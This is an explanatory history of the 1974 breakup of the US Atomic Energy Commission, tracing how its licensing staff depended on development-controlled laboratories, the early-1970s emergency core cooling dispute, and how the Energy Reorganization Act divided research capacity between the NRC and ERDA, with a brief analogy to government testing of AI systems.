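# The 1974 breakup of the US Atomic Energy Commission and where its technical expertise went

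## What was the Atomic Energy Commission, and who did its technical work?

The United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the federal agency responsible for military and civilian nuclear energy from 1947 to January 1975. It produced nuclear weapons, paid for research on reactors, encouraged electricity companies to build nuclear plants, and licensed those plants. Congress abolished it with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which gave the licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the development work and the government's nuclear laboratories to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). ERDA became part of the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977.

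The new regulator therefore had to judge the safety of reactors without owning the test sites or employing most of the scientists it needed to do so. This difficulty predated the split, since the AEC's own licensing staff had never controlled the laboratories either. Governments that set up bodies to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar difficulty, because the developers have much of the relevant expertise.

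### From government monopoly to licensed industry

Congress created the AEC to take over the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly every plant that could produce it. A company needed a license to generate power with this material, and the AEC could not grant one until it had sent the President a report on the proposed use and Congress had had ninety days to consider it. Even data on power production was secret. According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom*, the Act mentioned peaceful uses, but the AEC put off any major civilian effort until weapons production was in order.

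Eight years later Congress changed course with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which allowed private companies to own and run reactors under license while the government kept title to the fuel. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change mostly to the Cold War. The country had no urgent need for more electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would be first with civilian reactors and would gain prestige and allies as a result.

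The new Act gave the AEC two civilian tasks: to encourage "widespread participation" in the peaceful use of atomic energy, as far as national defense and public health and safety allowed, and to license the participants and protect the public from them. For reactors that counted as research and development, section 104 limited the commission to the "minimum amount" of regulation needed to meet its safety duties. No reactor type had yet shown that it could compete with coal or oil, so the AEC licensed all the early power reactors under section 104. As a result, the Act's lightest standard applied to the plants that engineers knew least about.

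This pairing of promotion and regulation is the AEC's "dual mandate." People in the industry understood that one bad accident could ruin it, so a promoter had good reason to want safe plants. The two tasks conflicted when a precaution required extra time or money and nobody could say whether it was necessary, which happened often in the 1950s. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation," and Walker and Wellock report that many AEC officials agreed with him. *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (Gross, 1976) cites a 1956 law-review article in which Palfrey predicted that the commission would be under constant pressure from conflicting considerations.

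### The commissioners and the people around them

Five commissioners headed the AEC, each with one vote. The President appointed them for five-year terms with the Senate's consent. A general manager under them ran the agency day to day, through divisions such as weapons, production and reactor development.

At first the general manager ran regulation too. In October 1954 Kenneth Nichols, who then held the job, asked an agency lawyer named Harold Price to lead a task force on licensing. The task force led to the creation of a Division of Civilian Application, which had 85 people in Washington and 58 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, by the end of 1955. The division's name worried some commissioners, with reason, because it both wrote the rules for private companies and helped those companies develop. One of Price's two deputies worked mainly on promotion.

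The AEC later moved licensing from the general manager to a Director of Regulation, whose staff made up the Regulatory Division. By the early 1970s, as Gross describes it, the regulatory staff had no organizational link to the research staff. However, both staffs still answered to the same five commissioners, who had the final say.

Two bodies outside this chain of command also mattered. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was a panel of up to fifteen part-time experts from outside the government who reviewed reactor hazards independently of the staff. It grew out of a committee that the physicist Edward Teller had chaired in the late 1940s. Teller asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and devise equipment that would prevent it. The committee members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they succeeded, they judged the designers' analysis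 inadequate. The first engineer on the committee objected that safeguards should be based on experience, not theory, and resigned after one meeting, citing other duties. The other members continued to rely on theory because there was very little experience to draw on.

The Safeguards Committee was also less separate from the AEC than it looked. In 1956 C. Rogers McCullough, its chairman since 1953, took leave from the Monsanto Chemical Company to serve for about a year as Price's deputy for hazards evaluation, while remaining chairman. He therefore took part in both of the reviews that were supposed to check each other. Mazuzan and Walker note that this troubled some of the committee's members.

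Congress oversaw the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. All bills on atomic energy went to the committee, and the law required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed." The committee mostly pushed the AEC to move faster. In 1956 two of its members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, proposed that the AEC itself build six pilot plants of different designs, and the bill narrowly failed. But the committee was sometimes stricter than the AEC. When AEC chairman Lewis Strauss argued in 1954 that licensing reactor operators would be too much of a burden, committee members told him that the public interest required it, and the requirement went into the Act.

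### Laboratories that the government owned and others ran

Almost none of the people named so far did experiments. The AEC's scientists worked at large government sites, and most were not civil servants.

The arrangement dated from the war. The Army had built the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories with public money and hired companies and universities to staff and run them. When the AEC took over at the end of 1946, the law did not require it to continue this arrangement. But the commissioners saw no workable alternative, since hiring thousands of scientists, engineers and technicians directly would have meant long delays, and none of them felt strongly that direct employment would be better. The contracts also gave private firms their only practical way to learn the trade while the 1946 Act barred them from owning nuclear plants.

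The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and Union Carbide ran the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. General Electric took over the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, from Du Pont. A consortium of eastern universities ran Brookhaven, on Long Island. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, was the important site for civilian reactors. It had grown out of the University of Chicago's wartime laboratory, and the commission made it the chief center for reactor development in December 1947. Most of the experimental reactors Argonne designed were built at a remote testing station near Arco, Idaho.

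The government built the AEC's facilities, but "the workers were employees of the contractors, not the government," according to a National Academies Press volume in which W. Kenneth Davis, the AEC's director of reactor development from 1955 to 1958, appears. The AEC could keep a small administrative staff and leave much to its field offices and contractors. Contractors at some sites were very independent. At Savannah River, a weapons-material complex in South Carolina, government officials sometimes had to ask the contractor's permission to visit, according to the National Archives' *Foreign Affairs* page.

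It was important to the regulators that the AEC's Division of Reactor Development, on the promotional side of the agency, directed the laboratories' reactor research. The division had another reason to be close to industry from January 1955, when the AEC began a program to get demonstration plants built. Under it, the AEC offered to do agreed research for companies in its national laboratories free of charge, waived fuel-use charges for seven years, and subsidized additional research. A laboratory could therefore help develop a reactor that the AEC would then have to license.

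### What could go wrong in a light-water reactor

In a power reactor, uranium atoms split inside long metal-clad fuel rods, which heat the coolant around them. That heat makes steam, which drives a turbine. The coolant in a light-water reactor is ordinary water, which carries heat away from the fuel and also slows the neutrons released when atoms split. If the neutrons weren't slowed, the chain reaction would die out.

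Light-water reactors come in two main versions. In a pressurized-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling, and the water's heat passes through a steam generator to a separate loop of water. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the core and the steam goes to the turbine, which saves the cost of the steam generator. General Electric developed the boiling-water type for sale, drawing heavily at first on AEC research at Argonne. Other designs competed with these two in the 1950s, including reactors that used liquid sodium as coolant, but by 1963 the light-water types had clearly won.

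Suppose a large pipe in such a plant breaks, causing what engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident. Much of the hot, pressurized water flashes into steam and rushes out. The chain reaction stops, but the radioactive fragments of split atoms still give off heat as they decay, at first around 6 or 7 percent of what the reactor produced at full power. In a plant that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 200 megawatts, in fuel that has lost its cooling. The metal cladding can overheat within minutes and react with steam, and then the fuel can melt and release its radioactive contents.

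The emergency core cooling system (ECCS), the main defense, uses tanks and pumps to force fresh water into the core before the fuel gets too hot. The water may not get there, because some of it could escape through the same break and steam rising from the hot fuel could hold back the rest. Designers could calculate whether the water would reach the core, but checking the calculation took large and expensive experiments, and the lack of them led to a bitter public dispute in the early 1970s.

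### An application, from first meeting to operating license

In the 1954 Act, Congress required a company to get a construction permit before building a plant and, once the plant was built, a license to load fuel and operate it.

In the 1950s the process began with informal meetings, many of which were long. Price's staff went over the reactor concept and the proposed site with the company's engineers, pointed out problems, and passed on findings from AEC laboratories. The company then filed a formal application. Its main part was a hazards summary report that described the reactor and the site, listed what might go wrong, and estimated how much radioactive material could escape. Several AEC divisions read parts of the application. The Division of Reactor Development, whose job was to get reactors built, judged whether the applicant was technically competent.

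The hazards report went to a Hazards Evaluation Branch under Price and, separately, to the Safeguards Committee. When the branch joined Price's division in 1955, it had a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries. A year later it had fourteen professionals. The branch and the committee each sent a recommendation to the commissioners, who decided. The public could see the application but not the staff's safety analysis, the committee's report or the meeting minutes. Even the Joint Committee did not routinely receive the safety recommendations.

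By the early 1970s the procedure was more formal and more open. Gross describes about a year of review by the regulatory staff and the Safeguards Committee, followed by a mandatory public hearing before a three-member licensing board, usually one lawyer and two technical experts. At the operating stage there was a hearing only if someone whose interests were affected asked for one. The Director of Regulation then issued the license, refused it, or attached conditions.

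At the first stage, the AEC required "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant without undue risk to the public. It did not insist on complete technical data. Instead, it granted a conditional permit and assumed that someone would answer the open questions by the time the plant was ready. AEC officials knew that this was debatable, but they saw no other way to license designs that were still changing, given that the government wanted nuclear power soon. The weakness of this approach was that the company had spent its money by the second stage, so refusing a license was far more costly than it would have been at the start.

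In 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor meant to produce more fuel than it consumes, at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie. The commissioners granted the construction permit although the Safeguards Committee had reservations. Walker and Wellock treat the case as early evidence that the wish to promote nuclear power could influence the AEC's judgment of safety.

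In 1957 McCullough listed some of the gaps in knowledge about reactors. Nobody fully understood how steel and other metals behaved under stress in a reactor, or how radiation changed the materials around it. The reactions of water with uranium, zirconium and aluminum needed more study, as did methods for cleaning up a large area after an accident. A reviewer reading a hazards report could spot a doubtful assumption about any of these, but to find out whether it was true he needed an experiment, and often a reactor to do it on.

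The AEC did run such experiments. Between 1953 and 1962 Argonne built a series of five small boiling-water reactors, known as BORAX, at the Idaho station. The engineers tested the first one at length, then deliberately let its power surge until part of the core melted. The test confirmed that the reaction damped itself as the water turned to steam. Licensing reviewers needed facts of this kind and could not have worked them out with confidence without experiments.

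But the regulators had no control over the safety research program, according to Mazuzan and Walker, beyond asking for information on questions that came up in licensing. The historians describe a good deal of cooperation between the regulatory and development staffs, and say the arrangement seemed natural when the commission's first aim was a successful industry. That cooperation, however, depended on the development side's goodwill and priorities. The regulatory staff's other sources of test results were the applicants, plant owners and reactor manufacturers, the same companies whose safety claims it was supposed to check.

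## Why did the AEC's control of safety research become a case for splitting it?

The regulatory staff could manage with borrowed research while reactors were few and small. But in 1966 and 1967, utilities ordered 51 nuclear plants, most of them far larger than any then running. The staff now had to judge emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at a realistic size. Only the laboratories could run such tests, and the AEC's development side decided what work they did. The dispute over emergency cooling drew public attention to this arrangement and gave critics a concrete reason to say that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power.

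### Why the regulators needed the tests

Until the mid-1960s the AEC counted on the containment building, the heavy shell around a reactor, to hold in radioactive material even if the core melted. Larger plants undermined this assumption because their cores gave off more heat after shutdown, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards feared that molten fuel could burn through the steel reactor vessel and then through the concrete floor. People in the industry called this the "China syndrome" because the fuel would be melting down into the earth, as if toward China.

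*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) recounts how the committee's concern led the AEC to appoint a task force in October 1966 under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert from Oak Ridge. Six of the other members came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutes. A year later, the task force reported that containment might not survive a meltdown if the emergency core cooling system failed. Most members were satisfied that existing cooling systems would work, but Ergen and a few colleagues thought many of the conclusions were judgments rather than established facts and considered writing a dissent. The regulatory staff also found the test data inadequate. The AEC published the report, but the accompanying press release left out the findings.

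If containment could fail, the public's protection depended on the emergency core cooling system (ECCS), which manufacturers had designed largely with simplified computer calculations. The AEC planned to check those calculations in the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor (LOFT), a small reactor in Idaho meant to undergo a real loss of coolant, but the project was years late. Meanwhile, the regulatory staff kept licensing plants.

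### The division that held the budget

Milton Shaw directed the Division of Reactor Development and Technology, which had run the laboratories' reactor work since the 1950s under an earlier name. He was responsible both for developing new kinds of reactors and for safety research on all of them. The regulatory staff still controlled no research budget of its own, according to *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the Idaho site. Peter Morris, who headed reactor licensing, complained that Shaw's staff did not always tell the licensing staff what a project cost or when it would finish.

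Shaw thought much of this research was unnecessary. He believed strict engineering standards and reliable backup systems would prevent a meltdown, so studying how one would unfold moment by moment wasted money. Many engineers in industry agreed. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force on safety research, complained to Shaw that the AEC concentrated too much on accidents that were very unlikely. But Shaw's doubts mattered more than Rockwell's because Shaw funded the research that regulators used as evidence.

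Shaw also considered the fast breeder reactor more urgent. The AEC and the Joint Committee wanted a commercial breeder, which promised an almost unlimited supply of fuel. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman from 1961 to 1971, called it "a priority national goal." When budgets tightened in the late 1960s, Shaw cut safety research on the light-water plants that utilities were buying and increased it for the breeder. Walker puts spending on light-water safety research at more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s and about $23 million a year from 1968 to 1971. Breeder safety research received $5.2 million in fiscal year 1969 and $7 million in 1970.

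Robert Gillette, a reporter for *Science*, also found that the AEC had diverted or not spent $12 million, or 8.5 percent, of the money that Congress appropriated for reactor safety research between 1965 and 1968. In Idaho, where the contractor was laying off researchers, some people suspected Shaw of taking money from LOFT to pay for the breeder. The budget history only partly supports this suspicion, because LOFT's own funding rose slowly and the cuts fell mainly on the smaller experiments around it, some of which had to stop.

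Shaw did not make these choices alone. The Bureau of the Budget was seeking savings across the government because of the Vietnam War and President Johnson's social programs. It asked the AEC why safety research should keep growing when the agency was already licensing plants it had judged safe. The commissioners could have ordered Shaw to spend more on light-water reactors, but they wanted the breeder as much as he did. Walker thinks even loud protests from the regulatory staff would have been futile.

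### What the Semiscale tests showed

In November and December 1970 the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, the contractor in charge of these experiments, ran four tests on Semiscale, a small model of the cooling circuit of a pressurized-water reactor. The model used electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel, and its core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. The researchers heated the core, let the cooling water escape as it would through a broken pipe, and then injected emergency water.

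Hardly any of that water reached the core. High steam pressure in the vessel, created by the escaping coolant, held the water back, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break. In February 1971 the contractor reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant."

Engineers disagreed about what this meant for a real plant. Semiscale had a single loop of piping, while a commercial reactor had two to four, so water in the model had fewer routes to the core and was more likely to leave through the break. Other experiments, on core sprays and heat transfer, had turned out as predicted, and the regulatory staff did not conclude that existing designs were fundamentally flawed. But nobody had predicted the Semiscale result, and the computer programs that failed to do so were the same kind that manufacturers used to show that their full-size systems would work. One scientist on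 the project said he and his colleagues were "pretty sure" they could flood a real core, but they could not put a number on the margin of safety.

The tests showed that the calculations behind the emergency core cooling system could be badly wrong, but not that the system would fail in a commercial plant. Larger experiments were needed to find out whether the error mattered at full size.

Oak Ridge studies of how a loss of coolant would affect the fuel rods' metal cladding added to the uncertainty. Industry tests had suggested that the cladding would swell by no more than 60 percent, but the Oak Ridge team found that the swelling might exceed 100 percent, which could block the cooling channels. Manufacturers also claimed that the cladding would survive as long as it stayed below 2,700 °F, but at Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 °F and after 35 minutes at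 1,950 °F. A safe limit would therefore have to account for time as well as temperature.

In March 1971 Harold Price, the director of regulation, told a task force to reassess the cooling systems. Price's technical adviser, Stephen Hanauer, chaired it. Hanauer went to Andrew Pressesky, who handled nuclear safety for Shaw, and learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho would soon lose their jobs without more money. The contractor had taken the Semiscale apparatus apart to build a better version, and there was no money to reassemble it. "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" Hanauer asked. Pressesky told him about the fuel-rod results.

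In June the AEC stopped funding those fuel-rod experiments, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), which largely sides with the AEC's challengers. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, wrote to the AEC that he and his colleagues were "astounded." He pointed out that nobody really knew what would happen in a reactor core during a loss-of-coolant accident.

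### Interim limits and outside challengers

The AEC tried to keep the Semiscale results quiet and at first withheld them even from the Joint Committee. On May 26, 1971, the *Washington Post* reported the story on its front page. By then, Seaborg had begun asking the White House budget office for emergency money for light-water safety research, which he had never done before. He got $2 million. George Kavanagh, Shaw's superior, told the Joint Committee that the AEC needed another $30 million or $40 million.

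In June the commissioners issued interim criteria for the ECCS without waiting for Hanauer's task force to finish. The criteria required that, after a loss of coolant, the cladding get no hotter than 2,300 °F, no more than 1 percent of it react with water or steam, and the system cool it before it became brittle. Because of the Semiscale results, manufacturers also had to assume that any emergency water injected during the first rush of steam would miss the core.

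*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* calls these limits "remarkably convenient" for the industry, since every reactor operating or awaiting a license could meet them. That is a little unfair, because a few plants could comply only by reducing their power, by an estimated 7 or 8 percent at the two Turkey Point reactors in Florida. But Walker, who wrote his history at the NRC, agrees that the commissioners acted mainly for political reasons. More than fifty plant applications were under review, the Joint Committee was about to hold hearings on licensing delays, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder.

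The most effective challenge came from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, especially in weapons. UCS took up reactor safety almost by chance in the spring of 1971, when Daniel Ford, a recent economics graduate, noticed that the public had thirty days to request a hearing on the Pilgrim plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts, and persuaded the group to request one. In July UCS published a report on the Semiscale failures, and both NBC and CBS covered the report that evening. In October it published a critique of the interim criteria.

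Ford did most of this work with two physicists, Henry Kendall and James MacKenzie. Kendall later admitted that at the start he was unsure of the most basic differences between the two types of light-water reactor. The three men had no laboratory of their own, but the civilian program's reports were not secret, and the physicists could follow the calculations in them. In November 1971 the three visited Oak Ridge and were surprised to find that scientists there shared many of their doubts. Donald Trauger, an associate director of the laboratory, reported to Shaw that Kendall was using its fuel-rod data properly. After the visit, people who wrote the AEC's reports were willing to talk to its challengers.

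### The hearing of 1972 and 1973

Opponents of individual plants were now raising objections about emergency cooling in one licensing case after another. In one case, according to a federal appeals court opinion published on Justia, the licensing board treated these objections as challenges to the AEC's own rules and reserved them for possible referral to the commissioners. On November 26, 1971, the AEC announced a national hearing to settle the emergency cooling question for every plant. The following month, the board for Indian Point 2, north of New York City, said it did not have enough information about the cooling system to grant a license.

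The hearing ran from January 1972 to July 1973. It took up 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to Walker and Wellock. Sixty citizens' groups took part as a coalition called the Consolidated National Intervenors, with the Union of Concerned Scientists as its technical arm. Kendall had to teach, so Ford questioned many of the witnesses, alongside the coalition's lawyer, Myron Cherry. The AEC refused to let them subpoena people or documents, but under threat of a lawsuit it released most of the internal memoranda Cherry had demanded.

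The memoranda revealed a dispute within the regulatory staff. Morris Rosen, head of the branch that assessed the performance of reactor systems, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, had written to Hanauer's task force on June 1, 1971, before the commissioners issued the interim criteria. They warned that predictions of how the cooling systems would perform were too uncertain to base licenses on. At the hearing Colmar called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason" and said that reactors should run at lower power until experiments provided better information. Rosen had by then lost his post and become an adviser, a move he said he had to regard as a promotion.

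Norman Lauben, a member of the task force, testified that a 20 percent reduction in one variable in the calculations could be enough to turn an acceptable system into one that might not prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said the uncertainty in measuring that variable was at least 20 percent. Hanauer thought the criteria were conservative enough but conceded under questioning that Lauben understood this subject better than he did.

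The Oak Ridge scientists were just as critical. P. L. Rittenhouse, the metallurgist whose fuel-rod work the AEC had ended, testified that many people in the laboratories and at headquarters shared his reservations. When Cherry asked him to support this, he read a list of 28 names. One of them was Cottrell, who had sent headquarters a long letter saying his group was "not certain" the criteria would give reasonable assurance of safety. One of Cottrell's superiors had later asked for the letter back, claiming it was only a draft, but Cottrell's testimony established that it was not.

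James Schlesinger, who had succeeded Seaborg as chairman, asked Oak Ridge's director, Alvin Weinberg, to make sure his staff testified candidly. Weinberg passed on the message but complained that the AEC had involved the laboratories closely in preparing testimony for the hearing and not in writing the criteria that the hearing was about. He also told Schlesinger that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked against full-scale experiments.

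In Idaho the restrictions were more direct. Curtis Haire managed nuclear safety work for Aerojet Nuclear, the AEC's main contractor for light-water safety research. He testified that Shaw's office reviewed the laboratory's reports before publication, and that Aerojet had to remove nearly all discussion of what the Semiscale tests implied for real cooling systems. He thought Shaw's division wanted to avoid spending time on questions from the public. When Cherry asked Shaw whether this was censorship, Shaw largely accepted the term and defended the practice. He said people working for the AEC should report facts and not speculate.

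Haire later lost his position and moved to "program development," amid denials that his testimony was the reason. Aerojet's president had warned that employees whose comments damaged relations with the AEC might not keep the same jobs. Shaw did not employ these scientists, but he had power over them because their company depended on his division for its contract. At Oak Ridge, Weinberg could protect people who had fallen out of favor with Shaw only by moving them to parts of the laboratory that Shaw did not fund.

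Shaw testified that the criteria were adequate and that no important experimental data were missing. Ford then asked him whether the criteria's formula for heat transfer from the fuel to the coolant described steady conditions or the rapidly changing conditions of an accident. Shaw could not recall whether he had ever considered the question in those terms, or whether he had read the report that the criteria cited for the formula.

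Cross-examination tends to produce embarrassing moments, and none of this proved that an ECCS would fail. Walker argues that the controversy obscured the worst-case assumptions in the AEC's requirements and the experiments that had gone well, and that the open technical questions turned out to be answerable. The evidence was stronger that many of the people who knew most about emergency cooling doubted the AEC's official position, and that the AEC had adopted it without properly consulting them.

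The commissioners' final rule, announced in December 1973, lowered the maximum cladding temperature from 2,300 to 2,200 °F. It kept a 1 percent limit on the overall reaction of cladding with water or steam, and barred oxidation deeper than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point. Cladding oxidizes more the longer it stays hot, so this second limit addressed the brittleness that the Oak Ridge team had found. Plant owners also had to show that the core would keep a shape that water could cool and that cooling would continue for as long as necessary. Walker and Wellock describe the changes from the interim criteria as small but important.

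### The dual mandate or the research budget?

Critics said that the AEC served the companies it was supposed to regulate. The emergency cooling dispute supports this charge only in part, because resistance to stricter regulation was at least as strong inside the agency as outside it. Reactor manufacturers objected to much of what the AEC asked for, and at a 1969 meeting one of their representatives complained that LOFT was "soaking up money and manpower." But when the interim criteria came out, the manufacturers did not find them unreasonable, while Shaw thought they were too conservative.

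Defenders of the AEC could argue that licensing was already separate from development, and Walker found that the development offices did not interfere directly in regulatory proceedings. If so, the trouble came from Shaw's control of the research money, and the AEC could solve it by giving that control to someone else.

Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist who became chairman after Schlesinger left in January 1973, took light-water safety research away from Shaw that year and gave it to a new Division of Reactor Safety Research, whose staff later moved to the NRC. She also pressed for a large increase in funding. None of this required an act of Congress, which is good evidence that the AEC could have fixed the budget problem years earlier without being broken up.

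But Shaw's budget explains only part of what went wrong. The commissioners had supported his priorities, and they hurried out the interim criteria. Rosen worked on the regulatory side, outside Shaw's command, and still lost his post. Price, the director of regulation, had wanted to avoid any public discussion of the Semiscale tests until his task force reported.

The Calvert Cliffs case is a useful comparison because it did not involve research money. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their activities. The AEC read this duty narrowly. Under the rules it proposed that December, it would rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, and its licensing boards would consider environmental questions only if a party raised them. It also put off any such review until March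 1971. Environmentalists went to court over the Calvert Cliffs plant, which was under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On July 23, 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law made "a mockery of the Act."

The AEC had some practical reasons for its position, including a regulatory staff that could barely keep up with applications. The most important reason, according to Walker and Wellock, was the fear that environmental reviews would delay licenses. Fear of delays had also led the commissioners to issue the interim cooling criteria a month before the ruling. Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, persuaded his colleagues not to appeal. In October, less than three months before Rosen lost his post, Schlesinger told an industry audience that the AEC would no longer fight the industry's political and commercial battles and would act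 as "a referee serving the public interest."

The dual mandate therefore seems to have been the deeper cause, and it affected safety research mainly through Shaw's budget. The commissioners wanted nuclear power to grow quickly, so they let a development office decide which safety questions the laboratories would answer. Ray's reorganization improved the management of safety research, but a later chairman could have reversed it, since the same five commissioners still set priorities for both sides of the agency. A regulator with its own commissioners would not have that problem. It would still face pressure from the budget office for savings and from members of Congress for faster licensing, both of which had contributed to the trouble at the AEC.

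Some supporters of a split wanted it to speed up licensing. The idea of separate agencies dated from soon after the 1954 Act, and in the early 1970s it gained support from both frustrated companies and opponents of nuclear power. It became urgent when the 1973 Arab oil embargo set off an energy crisis. Nixon then asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, and presumably license them faster.

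## What did the 1974 Act give to each new agency?

The Energy Reorganization Act gave the NRC the AEC's licensing staff, a research budget and the right to buy research from other agencies. It gave ERDA nearly all the facilities where that research could be done. Congress had two reasons to pass the Act, and the more urgent one was an energy shortage. The bill's supporters wanted a single federal agency, built from the AEC's laboratories and development staff, to develop every source of energy. The licensing staff had no place in such an agency, so the plan also suited people who wanted a separate regulator.

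### From a natural resources department to an energy agency

President Nixon's first plan would have kept the AEC intact. In January 1971 he proposed merging seven cabinet departments into four, including a Department of Natural Resources built around the Interior Department. According to *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the later bill, the new department would have taken over policy and funding for the AEC's research and development. The AEC would have kept its operating functions and its identity, and so would have continued to both promote and regulate nuclear power. The committee held hearings that summer but never sent the plan to the full Senate.

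Nixon tried again on June 29, 1973, with a plan that put much more emphasis on energy research. It called for a Department of Energy and Natural Resources, a separate ERDA based on the AEC's development programs, and a five-member Nuclear Energy Commission to license reactors. He also announced a five-year, $10 billion energy research program. Unlike his earlier plan, this one would absorb the AEC into ERDA. The committee gave two reasons for the change, neither related to how well the AEC regulated reactors: the growing importance of energy research and a wish to make "optimum use of the already existing AEC facilities and capacity."

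The energy shortage grew much worse that autumn. In a televised address on November 7, Nixon asked Congress to consider ERDA and the licensing commission separately from the proposed department, which was controversial and would have delayed them. He presented ERDA as a step toward making the country self-sufficient in energy. Two matching bills soon followed, S. 2744 in the Senate and H.R. 11510 in the House.

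The committee accepted Nixon's argument. The country's oil imports had risen by a third in a year, yet energy had received only 3.8 percent of federal research and development money in fiscal year 1973. When the bill reached President Ford in October 1974, his budget office sent him a memorandum, included in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), that listed three major purposes. The first was to consolidate energy research, the second was to separate nuclear promotion from regulation, "a reform long sought by many groups," and the third was to create a council to coordinate energy policy.

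The Senate committee held hearings on the bill from December 1973 to March 1974. Early witnesses included two participants in the emergency cooling dispute, Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge and Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists. Environmental and citizens' groups told the committee that ERDA might favor nuclear power over other energy sources and that the new regulator needed adequate powers. The committee called AEC chairman Dixy Lee Ray back to respond, then amended the bill on both points.

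The fear that nuclear work would dominate ERDA was reasonable, since the AEC would supply about 90 percent of its budget. The committee wanted ERDA's top two officials to have experience with several kinds of energy. It also proposed a minimum share of funding for each civilian program, so that solar power and conservation would not lose all their funding to reactors.

### A new commission instead of a renamed one

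The administration's bill would have changed little about regulation. It renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission and kept the Regulatory Division as it was, under a single director. The sitting AEC commissioners would have stayed in office without a new Senate vote.

The Senate Committee on Government Operations objected to this automatic succession. All five commissioners were Republicans, and the AEC was the only federal regulatory commission whose law required neither political balance nor a fair representation of interests. The committee also thought the new, purely regulatory job differed enough from the old one that the President and the Senate should choose the commissioners again. Its advisers warned that replacing the commissioners by law might look like Congress removing executive officials, a power the Constitution does not give it. Abolishing the AEC and creating a new body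 avoided this problem.

The committee also wanted three of the five commissioners to have expertise, as far as practicable, in nuclear safety technology, health science and environmental science. The final text appears in the U.S. Senate's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the report of the conference committee that settled the differences between the two houses. The conferees kept a rule that no more than three commissioners could belong to one party, but they dropped the requirement for expertise, so a President could appoint five commissioners with no technical training.

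The committee abolished the post of Director of Regulation. The AEC had needed one because its commissioners spent so much of their time on development. The new commissioners would only regulate, so they could supervise the work themselves through three directors of equal rank, responsible for reactor safety, the security of nuclear materials, and safety research. The conferees kept this structure but changed "shall" to "may" in the committee's provision that each director report directly to the commissioners. They also gave the chairman executive control of staff and spending.

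When the House bill went to conference, it still called the regulator the Nuclear Energy Commission. The Senate committee preferred Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission, and the conferees chose Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### How the research clause changed

The administration's bill gave the regulators only a small role in research. ERDA would work with them to set priorities for the safety research it did for them in its own facilities. The Senate Committee on Government Operations thought this would leave the regulators using ERDA's staff or outside contractors, much as they already did, and only evaluating the results.

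The committee considered that inadequate because the Regulatory Division had been "wholly dependent" on the development side for research staff and facilities. It also pointed to the growing number of defects, abnormal events and shutdowns at light-water plants. The AEC itself said nearly half of these might come from faulty design or manufacture. A regulator with its own research program would be better able to check manufacturers' design claims.

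The committee therefore wrote a new section creating an Office of Nuclear Safety Research, with its own staff and a director who reported directly to the commissioners. The director could "engage in or contract for" any research that he recommended and the commissioners thought necessary for regulation. ERDA and every other federal agency had to cooperate in setting priorities for this work and supply research services on request, in their own facilities or by contract. The regulator would reimburse them.

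In its report, the committee explained that by cooperation on priorities it meant that ERDA should move the regulator's projects ahead of other work when safety justified it. Because the agency would operate all the nuclear facilities, the committee thought ERDA had a special obligation to make them available, particularly LOFT, the loss-of-coolant test reactor in Idaho, and the Power Burst Facility, a fuel-testing reactor at the same site.

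The committee also added a right of physical access. The Atomic Energy Act already entitled regulators to the development side's information, but it did not guarantee that they could enter a laboratory. The committee's example was the Fast Flux Test Facility, a reactor then planned for breeder research. Regulators would be able to observe and evaluate safety tests there, but not license the facility. The committee expected this access to speed up licensing, since regulators would learn about problems in a new reactor type before companies tried to sell it.

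The conferees turned this section into section 205 of the Act, and the new office became the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research. The U.S. Senate text gives its director whatever functions the commissioners delegate, including "developing recommendations for research" and "engaging in or contracting for research" that the commissioners consider necessary. The conferees kept ERDA's obligations on priorities, paid services and access, with small changes in wording. They also required every federal agency to give the NRC, for payment, any information and research services that the agency had or could reasonably acquire.

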